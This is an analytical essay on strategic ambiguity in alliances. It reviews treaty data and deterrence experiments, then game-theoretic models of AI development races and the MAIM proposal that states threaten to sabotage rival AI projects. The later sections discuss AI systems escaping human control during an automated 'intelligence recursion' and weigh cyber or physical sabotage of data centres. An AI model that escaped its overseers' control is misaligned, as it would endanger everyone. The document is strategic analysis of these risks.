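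The bias can also make firm promises look bad. Britain signed a very firm treaty with Poland on 25 August 1939, a week before Germany invaded, because an invasion was likely. The treaty did not cause the invasion. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, suggests that other firm pacts may also have been last attempts to deter a likely attack.

Comparing vague treaties with precise ones partly means comparing different kinds of ally, since some research suggests that certain governments are more likely to choose loose terms. Benson (2013), in *Errata*, a list of corrections to his book, predicts that outside powers will avoid conditional promises when they can't see who started the fighting, and will choose either ambiguous or unconditional ones. The Americans had this problem around Quemoy. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that alliances among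 democracies more often require members to consult rather than fight. Democracies' defence pacts also more often limit when members must join in. Leppo, in a dissertation on two-country defence pacts since the Second World War, found that treaties define their triggers more precisely when the stronger ally is more reliable, up to a point.

### What counts as an ambiguous alliance

Benson sorted the alliance treaties of 1816 to 2000 by what would oblige a member to fight. Of 259 alliances meant to deter attacks, 74 promised to defend the ally no matter what, 139 promised help only if someone outside the alliance started the fighting, and 46 were ambiguous, with no automatic duty to intervene.

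The ambiguous group mixes treaties that let members stay out of a war, treaties that let them decide how much help to send once it has begun, and treaties that excuse them if their ally provoked the attack. The 1954 treaty between the United States and Chiang Kai-shek's government belongs in this group because each side promised only to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so Congress could refuse. Many American treaties contain this clause. In Chiang's treaty it applied to Taiwan as well as to other territory, so the coding doesn't capture the difference between a firm promise about Taiwan and a vague one about Quemoy.

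The Triple Alliance of 1882 between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy is in the group because it covered only unprovoked attacks. Italy used that condition to stay neutral in 1914, arguing that Austria-Hungary had been the aggressor. This looks more like a conditional promise than strategic ambiguity, since the doubt was about how Italy would judge the facts. American policy on Taiwan, the best-known ambiguous policy, is missing because the collection includes only treaties. Since the defense treaty with Taiwan lapsed, that policy has rested on a domestic law and presidents' statements.

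The totals also depend on judgement. In his earlier article, Benson counted 64 unconditional, 139 conditional and 64 ambiguous commitments. One treaty can contain several commitments, which partly explains why the book's totals differ. It can't explain why the unconditional group is larger in the book, so he must also have reclassified some treaties or added new ones. His statistical results are based on the article's data.

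### The effect on challengers

Benson's test uses 172,196 observations, each of which is one country's opportunity to start a dispute with one other country in one year. A dispute means a threat, display or use of force. He controlled for whether the two countries were both democracies or neighbours, how evenly matched they were, how similar their alliances were and how long they had been at peace. A country with no alliance had about a 0.63 percent chance each year of a given rival starting a dispute with it.

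| Promise held by the possible target | Estimated change in the chance of a dispute | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 25 percent higher | 1 to 56 percent higher |
| Conditional | 18 percent lower | 3 to 29 percent lower |
| Ambiguous | 4 percent lower | 21 percent lower to 18 percent higher |

The ranges, and the estimate for ambiguous promises, follow from Benson's published coefficients and standard errors. The estimate is too uncertain to tell whether vague promises deter. Its range includes most of the range for conditional promises, so these figures don't show that conditional promises deter better than vague ones, although Benson concludes that only conditional promises deter. The 30,123 observations behind the estimate for ambiguous promises come from only 64 commitments, because a long-lived treaty with many members produces thousands of country pairs.

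Even the clearest result is small in absolute terms. A conditional promise reduced the yearly chance of a dispute from 0.63 to 0.52 percent, or about one fewer dispute per 900 opportunities. Consistent with deterrence theory, the effect was larger for minor powers with a conditional promise from a major power. Their yearly risk of a violent dispute with a given rival fell from 0.51 to 0.31 percent. By contrast, a major power with an unconditional promise from another major power was much more likely to face a violent dispute. Benson thinks rivals may have feared that such a power would strike first.

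Benson's tables also show, though he does not discuss it, that minor powers with ambiguous promises faced about a third fewer nonviolent disputes, such as threats and shows of force, but no clear reduction in violent ones. If the effect is real, a vague promise discourages a rival from minor provocations but does little against one that is ready to fight. It would also count against the idea that vagueness invites probing, as it seems to have done at Quemoy in 1958. But this is one of four estimates for ambiguous promises, the other three show no clear effect, and Benson had not predicted it.

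To check how much his results depended on a few unusual cases, Benson removed the 300 most influential observations, and his main findings held. An older finding, that offensive alliances lead to more disputes, did not hold when 215 of the 69,730 observations, many from the Second World War, were removed. The estimated deterrent effect of conditional promises changed when he stopped controlling for whether countries were neighbours or had similar alliances, which is a weakness in that result.

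### Whether defence pacts deter at all

Most other researchers have treated defence pacts as a single group. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a press release about research by Brett Ashley Leeds and Jesse Johnson, reports that countries with defence pacts are less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. Leeds and Johnson examined agreements from 1816 to 2001. But when Benson took an earlier analysis by Leeds that ended in 1944 and extended it to 2000, the deterrent effect of defence pacts disappeared. The two studies cover almost the same period, so the disagreement must come largely from how the researchers designed their tests.

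Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, used a different design. They divided the record into ten-year windows, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after. They concluded that defence pacts do not deter conflict and may provoke it. Comparing each state with its own past controls for many differences between states. But governments sometimes sign alliances because they see danger coming, as Britain and Poland did, and conflict would then rise after the signing even if the alliance had prevented some of it. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) took the study as evidence that alliances do not prevent war and advised policymakers to judge them by other benefits, which is more than the design can support.

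Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their result holds under many of these changes in method. James Morrow then reanalysed both teams' data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* and argued that both had included cases that cannot separate deterrence from provocation. He found signs that alliances provoke only when the two states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and that they deter when there is such a history. This plausibly reconciles the findings, because a new alliance in a calm region may alarm a neighbour that had no plans to attack, whereas a neighbour in an old rivalry is already alarmed. China and Taiwan, and the two Koreas, are old rivalries of this kind.

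An ally's military strength and foreign-policy positions also matter for deterrence, according to a study of disputes from 1816 to 2000 by Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu, described in Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). A vague promise from a strong ally with similar aims may therefore worry a challenger more than a firm one from a weak ally. But none of the studies by Leeds and her co-authors, or by their critics, compares vague pacts with firm ones.

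### Whether promises make protégés bolder

The usual reason for keeping a commitment vague is to restrain the protégé. In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) tested part of this argument by checking whether states with firm promises start more disputes. They separated out "revisionist" states, which had publicly called for a change in something such as territory or another country's government. Revisionist states with an unconditional promise started a dispute in 109 of 159 observations (69 percent), compared with 49 percent for those without one. States that were not revisionist hardly ever started disputes, with or without a promise.

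The paper calls the effect dramatic, but after allowing for other factors it reports that an unconditional promise raises a revisionist state's chance of starting a dispute only from 32.1 to 32.5 percent. The difference seems to be this small because of a calculation error. Adding up effects estimated for an average pair of states, for which disputes are very rare, gives exactly the reported figures. When calculated directly from the coefficients, the chance rises from about 34 to about 49 percent with an unconditional promise, but only to about 37 percent with a conditional one.

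By these numbers, moral hazard is substantial and making help conditional removes most of it, but there are two reasons for caution. Benson and colleagues do not report whether the alliance's own effect on revisionist states is statistically significant in their full model. Their measure of revisionism also seems to depend on records of disputes, since revisionist states started a dispute in half of their observations and other states did so in about three in a thousand. The study was meant to detect restraint, but a state that wanted more territory and held back for fear of losing its ally's support may not count as revisionist.

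The study also leaves out ambiguous promises, so although it supports the claim that firm promises embolden dissatisfied protégés, it provides no evidence on whether vague ones restrain them. The success of conditional promises suggests that an outside power could use them instead of vague ones when it can tell who started the fighting.

A protégé can grow bolder without dragging its ally into war. In *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011), Tongfi Kim distinguishes entanglement, in which an alliance draws a state into a costly conflict it would rather avoid, from entrapment, the narrower case in which the ally caused the trouble by taking risks that the treaty did not cover. Kim argues that entrapment is rare because governments write their obligations with this danger in mind. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley looked for cases of American entanglement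 since 1945 and found only five candidates: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considers even these doubtful.

These findings are good evidence against the fear that any alliance will pull a great power into its allies' quarrels, but much weaker evidence that the United States could safely promise more. Beckley says entanglement is rare partly because American governments exploit loopholes and sidestep commitments that have become too dangerous. If so, closing the loopholes could make entanglement more common.

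Firm treaties also leave more doubt than their wording suggests. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2018 that states honoured their alliance commitments in about half of the cases that arose in wars from 1816 to 2003, and honoured defence pacts in 41 percent. In the first worked example, any probability of intervention from 0.4 to 0.7 restrained both rivals, so a defence pact with that record would fall just inside the range. But challengers tend to attack when they expect the ally to stay out, so wars over-represent unreliable allies, and the average pact is probably more dependable than the 41 percent figure implies. Wolford and a colleague argue in a game-theory paper, *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, that unreliable alliances can discourage war.

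### Laboratory games with uncertain punishment

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who receives which promise. The closest laboratory equivalent of an outside power is a player who can pay to punish someone for treating another player badly. In a game Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran in 2004, one player divided a sum of money with a second, who had no say, while a third watched and could give up some of their own money to reduce the first player's earnings. Almost two-thirds of the third players punished unfair divisions. In further games, injured players punished much more heavily than onlookers. The same difference, on a larger scale, makes a threat to defend someone else harder to believe than a threat to defend oneself.

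Other experiments vary the punishment itself. Lana Friesen (2012) found that increasing a penalty's severity deterred violations better than an equivalent increase in its probability. If governments behaved the same way, a small chance of a devastating response would deter better than a large chance of a mild one with the same expected harm. However, studies of crime outside the laboratory have tended to find that the probability of punishment deters more than its severity.

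Uncertainty about the punishment can also deter. Tom Baker, Alon Harel and Tamar Kugler (2004) kept the expected penalty constant and found that people broke a rule less often when either the size or the probability of the penalty was uncertain. Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness (2012) let participants "speed" for a gain at the risk of a fine, and fewer did so when they did not know which enforcement system applied. But Cabrales and his colleagues found that unknown odds made no difference on average in their group contribution game.

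One reason for the mixed results may be that people do not always dislike unknown odds. In *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), Martin Kocher, Amrei Marie Lahno and Stefan Trautmann tested more than 500 people with gambles over gains, losses and mixtures of the two. Participants avoided unknown odds when they had a moderate chance of winning something. When the gambles involved losses, or when the chances were far from even, they were indifferent to unknown odds or preferred them. This counts against the model in which unknown odds make both rivals plan for the worst, since a challenger weighing an attack usually has a lot to lose.

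None of these experiments includes a protégé, so they test only half of the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma, namely whether doubt deters an offender. Few experiments of any kind separate the effect of ambiguity from that of a low probability. If one group learns that help will certainly come and another that it might, the second group faces both a lower probability and vaguer odds, and either could explain a difference in behaviour.

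A better test would have three players, with gains and losses like those in the first worked example. One group would learn that the outsider will intervene with a probability of exactly 0.5. Another would learn only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, though the researcher would also set it at 0.5. Any difference between these two groups would come from ambiguity alone. Two more groups, one told that help is certain and the other that there will be none, would show whether the protégé provokes and the challenger attacks when the expected payoffs favor it.

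### From volunteers to governments

Survey experiments come closer to foreign policy. In *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (2021), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described an attack on another country to Americans and varied whether the United States had an alliance with that country. The alliance greatly increased support for intervention, especially where the costs were high and the stakes low. Signing a treaty therefore probably makes a democracy more likely to fight, as well as making others believe it will. But the experiment compared a treaty with no treaty, so it doesn't show how much of this effect a vaguely worded treaty would have.

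Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) ran a similar exercise with current and former members of Israel's parliament. Public threats and military mobilisation each made a foreign government seem more resolved to them. The size of the effect depended on the politicians' general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience. An outside power that sends one vague message to two governments may therefore leave them with quite different estimates of what it will do, which was enough to make both rivals gamble in the earlier example of mistaken beliefs.

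Two studies suggest that experiments on students and ordinary citizens tell us more about leaders than critics often claim. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti (2020) offered gambles to policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, who generally disliked unknown odds, as students usually do in the same kind of test.

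This makes laboratory evidence more useful than its critics allow, but these officials answered as individuals, with little at stake. A cabinet in a crisis argues with its generals, hears from its allies and worries about losing office. It may also see every option as a loss, as German leaders did in 1914 when they thought waiting would leave them weaker than Russia. Kocher and his colleagues found that people stop avoiding unknown odds when they gamble over losses.

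## Risk-taking in AI races, with and without an outsider

Most of the rivals in the crises discussed so far could keep what they had by doing nothing. In an AI race, a competitor that does nothing falls behind, so every competitor is in something like Germany's position in 1914, when waiting looked like a loss.

In an AI race, the dangerous act is rushing, for example by cutting safety tests short. This may be hard to see from outside, unlike an army crossing a border. Either rival can rush, so neither is clearly the challenger or the protégé. An accident could also harm the other rival and countries outside the race.

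Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states control this kind of risk more directly than the risk of war, because they can usually continue the same research more slowly. But they may not slow down if they don't know how far a rival has got. During the wartime race for the atomic bomb, some physicists working on it feared that a test could ignite the atmosphere, but the American government pressed on, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

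### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

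In this model, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and a maximum capability of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close, gains a reason to cut corners on safety. Adding competitors also increases the risk. With five teams, it is 60 percent even when no team knows any capability.

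Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that the better team does not always win. They call a race decisive when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In a very decisive race between bitter rivals, openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because rivals who can see that they are far apart compete less. Publishing capabilities might therefore reduce risk early in a technology's development but increase it near the end.

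The historical evidence is weaker than the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his stock of long-range missiles, and the Americans, believing they were behind, hurried to build their own. But in 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had built more than a thousand, so fear of falling behind cannot explain the later buildup. Nor does the number of missiles show that the Americans built them carelessly.

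In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The main concern is a laggard that is both capable and very hostile to the leader.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Competitors may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's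 *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors would slow down too, and all of them might be better off.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two firms would do so without a government forcing them. In the pattern of behaviour it analyses, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until its rival or the research catches up. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond what the research can handle, in which case both race.

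States may reason the way firms do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They built on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han and others, 2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that harms only themselves.

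The 340 people who completed the experiment played online in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round. For example, if one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

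A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often. The table shows what players would earn on average if they made the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

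| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Observed Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64 percent |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56 percent |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. They were not, even though two players who always chose Unsafe at 90 percent would earn about an eighth of what two safe players would. A separate test of participants' taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but this comparison is weak. The researchers added and recruited that group after seeing the earlier results, and South Africans made up 67 of its 97 members, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer statistically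 significant after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about a third higher for each step that player was behind. This result was just significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being behind was not linked to more risk-taking and, if anything, went with more caution. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these findings are exploratory, made after their original predictions had failed, and do not establish cause and effect.

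The rules also made losing safer than it would be in a real race, where a worldwide catastrophe would harm the losers too. In the game, only a winner could suffer a setback. With the risk of a setback at 90 percent, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could choose Safe once, then copy the rival and stay half a step behind. That would earn about 17 units on average, compared with 7 for matching the rival from the start.

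If the result about copying holds up, an outsider might do more good by showing each side that the other is being careful than by raising the penalty for carelessness. This is an inference, because the experiment had no outsider and its penalties came from chance.

### When a pause serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that a state always gains by racing. They argue that two states could each serve their own interests by pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant fields. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

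In their model each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins there is a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The result depends mainly on C, how bad the states think that catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. Let r be the risk from racing, W the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1) and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, the formulas reduce to the following:

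- If the other state pauses, pausing is better when C is above (W/2r)(1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1.
- If the other state races, pausing is better when C is above ((1 − r)W/2r)(e^(r/σ) − 1) − 1.

With r at 0.15, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each prefers to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Doubt about the technology makes a pause easier to sustain, because a state is less sure that cutting corners will win the race.

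When the lead is large, the leader can also pause while the laggard races. If σ is again 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both were equally careful, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The same division appears in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the follower never stops.

In the model, two states that both "pause" still finish the race, with perfect safety, and one of them wins the prize. During a real moratorium, neither state would win the prize, so the model is better evidence for careful development than for stopping. The 15 percent risk is an assumption loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

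Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024. These show that many people were worried, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. President Trump revoked one of the initiatives, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. The model also leaves out the problem of checking whether the other state has paused. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

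### Adding an outsider: an illustration

These models have two or more competitors but no outside power choosing whether to step in. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) comes close to including one. In its model, if others discover that a developer has skipped safety precautions, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. The example below goes further, but it is only an illustration with invented numbers.

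Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses Safe or Risky. If they choose the same, each wins half the time. Risky beats Safe three times in four. A risky project has a 20 percent chance of an accident, in which case the developer forfeits any prize and loses another 20. The example ignores anything a developer might gain from its rival's accident.

A risky developer facing a safe one wins 75 percent of the time and keeps the prize in 80 percent of those cases, which is worth 60 on average. Subtracting 4 for the average loss from accidents leaves 56. Two safe developers get 50 each, two risky ones get 36 each, and a safe developer facing a risky one gets 25. Each developer therefore does better with Risky whatever the other chooses, so both end up with 36, although they would get 50 each if both chose Safe.

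Now suppose an outsider might stop risky projects. Each risky project has the same independent chance of being stopped. If one is stopped, its developer loses 20 and its rival faces no competition. Against a safe rival, Risky yields 6 more than Safe if the outsider stays away, but being stopped changes the developer's payoff from 56 to −20, a difference of 76. Safe is therefore the better choice once the probability of being stopped exceeds 6/76, or about 8 percent. Against a risky rival, the threshold is about 12 percent. Between 8 and 12 percent, each developer does best by matching the choice it expects from the other, much like the states in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model. Above 12 percent, both choose Safe.

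An outsider might instead stop whichever project is about to win, whether or not it is safe. It also matters whether the rival then gets the prize or nobody does. The table gives the probability of intervention above which Safe is the better choice.

| What the outsider does | Against a safe rival | Against a risky rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stops risky projects, and the rival takes over the field | 8 percent | 12 percent |
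| Stops risky projects, and their chance of the prize lapses | 8 percent | 20 percent |
| Stops whoever is about to win, and the rival gets the prize | 14 percent | 21 percent |
| Stops whoever is about to win, and nobody gets the prize | 50 percent | 61 percent |

The trigger for intervention therefore matters as much as its probability. A 30 percent chance of intervention would make both developers careful under any of the first three policies, but both would still choose Risky under the last. An outsider that stops every winner gives developers only a weak reason to be careful, because being careful does not protect them and the intervention mainly makes winning less valuable. If the prize passes to the rival, a developer gains more from not being the one stopped, and a risky developer is more likely to be in front.

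Vagueness about the trigger also weakens deterrence. If the developers think that any intervention is equally likely to follow the first policy or the last, the probability of intervention needed to keep a developer acting safely when its rival does rises from 8 percent to about 14 percent. Schelling made a similar point when he complained about loopholes.

In the territorial examples, the usual reason for an outside power to stay vague is that a firm commitment could embolden the side it protects. This reason disappears when an outsider only punishes recklessness, because it protects neither developer and a firmer threat makes both more careful. The reason returns if developers also expect the outsider to cover their losses from accidents, as governments sometimes do for large banks. The 8 percent threshold then rises to 12.5 percent. A similar problem arises if the outsider would only ever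 stop one of the two developers, because the other has nothing to fear and keeps choosing Risky.

As in territorial crises, the rivals act on what they believe about the chance of intervention. A developer that puts its chance of being stopped at 5 percent will choose Risky whatever its rival does. The rival will then stay Safe only if it puts the chance at 12 percent or more, whereas 8 percent would have been enough if both were staying Safe. A threat that would have restrained both developers can therefore fail to restrain either if one of them is more optimistic about not being stopped.

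### Secrecy, speed and shared disasters

The example assumes that the outsider can tell which projects are risky, but developers have good reason to hide what they are doing. If the outsider notices only half of the risky projects, it has to stop about 16 percent of those it notices to give risky projects an overall 8 percent chance of being stopped. It may also stop careful projects by mistake. The more often it does, the more its policy resembles stopping winners at random, and the less a developer gains by being careful.

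A risky project may also finish before the outsider is sure that it is risky. Moving faster then both improves the chance of winning and leaves less time for anyone to intervene. A threat to intervene later could even speed up the race, just as NATO's promise of membership to Ukraine, with no date set, gave Russia a reason to act before Ukraine joined.

Accidents in the example harm only the developer that has them. Suppose each one also lowers the rival's payoff by 20. A safe developer facing a risky one now gets 21 instead of 25, and two risky developers get 32 each instead of 36. Risky is still better than Safe by the same amount as before, so the wider damage leaves both worse off without making either more careful.

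A disaster that could reach the outsider would change its position more than the developers'. The outsider would be taking risks to protect itself rather than somebody else, so its threat would be easier to believe, as a threat to defend one's own territory is. But an outsider that feared for its own safety might not wait to learn which project was careless. It might act against whichever was closest to finishing. States would make roughly the same threat against each other under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In the example, developers have the least reason to be careful when being closest to finishing is what triggers intervention.

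## Threats by rival states to sabotage AI projects

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known plan for deterring a rush to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to produce a stand-off between rival states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

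### Why a state would threaten sabotage

They argue that a rival's project is a threat whether it goes well or badly. A country that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might neutralise their nuclear forces. A country that lost control of one could endanger everyone.

The main concern in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human direction. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become decisive. The paper also argues that a country that rushed into a recursion would very probably lose control of it.

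A threatened state would begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and perhaps physical attacks on data centres. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and deny that they are advocating them. They say they are describing an existing situation, because large AI projects need data centres that are hard to hide or defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

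The proposal also includes measures to keep the stand-off stable. Governments would explain to each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would put data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. The stand-off would eventually give way to a slow recursion under international supervision, with states sharing the benefits.

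The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. MAIM instead relies on a state acting first to sabotage a rival's project. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

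### Whose intervention is in doubt

In a race between the United States and China, neither is an outside power. China would be defending itself if it sabotaged an American project, so its threat to do so is easier to believe than a promise to fight for another state. The usual reason for strategic ambiguity is that a firm threat could embolden a protégé, and here there is no protégé. Any argument for vagueness therefore has to be based on its effect on the state that owns the project.

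China is, however, an outsider to the competition among American companies. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that a state may have to deter private firms, whose interests can differ from their government's. A company may gain from finishing first even if its hurry endangers the country. If it also expects its government to deter or punish foreign saboteurs, it is a kind of protégé, and firm American protection could lead it to spend too little on security. This is an inference, and competition alone could explain such neglect.

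A foreign rival also has little reason to spare a careful company. In the race example, a threat to stop reckless projects made developers careful, but a threat to stop whoever was about to win had much less effect on their caution. MAIM combines the two threats, since a state would attack reckless projects if it feared an accident and any project close to success, however safe, if it feared domination. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest tying the threat to the riskiest methods to push a rival towards safer ones. But their argument implies that no state could accept a rival's victory, even a safe one, so the suggestion works only if the safer methods are also slow enough for others to keep up.

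### What would count as crossing the line

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worries that superintelligence could escape human control, set out seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do what the line is meant to prevent without crossing it, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly.

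MIRI doubts that fully automated AI research meets these conditions. Once it begins, there may be very little time left to respond. AI also takes over research gradually, so there may be no particular day when a company's research becomes fully automated. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

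Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, also has problems. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after its main training. A model built to write software also tends to become more useful for AI research, even if nobody intended that.

Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state can't convincingly threaten to punish something it can't see. It needs some of the information that inspections would provide before the threat will work.

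AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why that information would be hard to get. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but the counts can mislead, because a country stockpiling chips may only be planning a national cloud service. A better algorithm may leave little for a satellite to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies would have to follow many laboratories at once, and a spy who can see a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

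### Would sabotage work, and would anyone risk it?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

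Delaney is less pessimistic in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. A government that suspected tampering also might not trust its own models with military work, so even a false claim of sabotage could do some damage.

An attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND expects some attacks to be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure where that threshold lies. A small attack is also easier to deny, but it may achieve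 less.

To stop a project, a rival must notice it, dare to attack it and succeed, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose finishing a project is worth 100 to a state, and it costs 20 whether or not it succeeds. The state gives up only if its rival has more than an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing the project, a 60 percent chance of then daring to attack and a 50 percent chance of then succeeding, its overall chance is only 24 percent. The project is still worth 56 on average after costs.

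The rival could also threaten to punish the state for trying. In this example, each attack would have to inflict a further loss of about 117, more than the prize is worth. This supports MIRI's view that MAIM would probably have to rely on threats against targets other than AI projects. MIRI thinks such threats are much more likely to escalate than attempts to disable the project.

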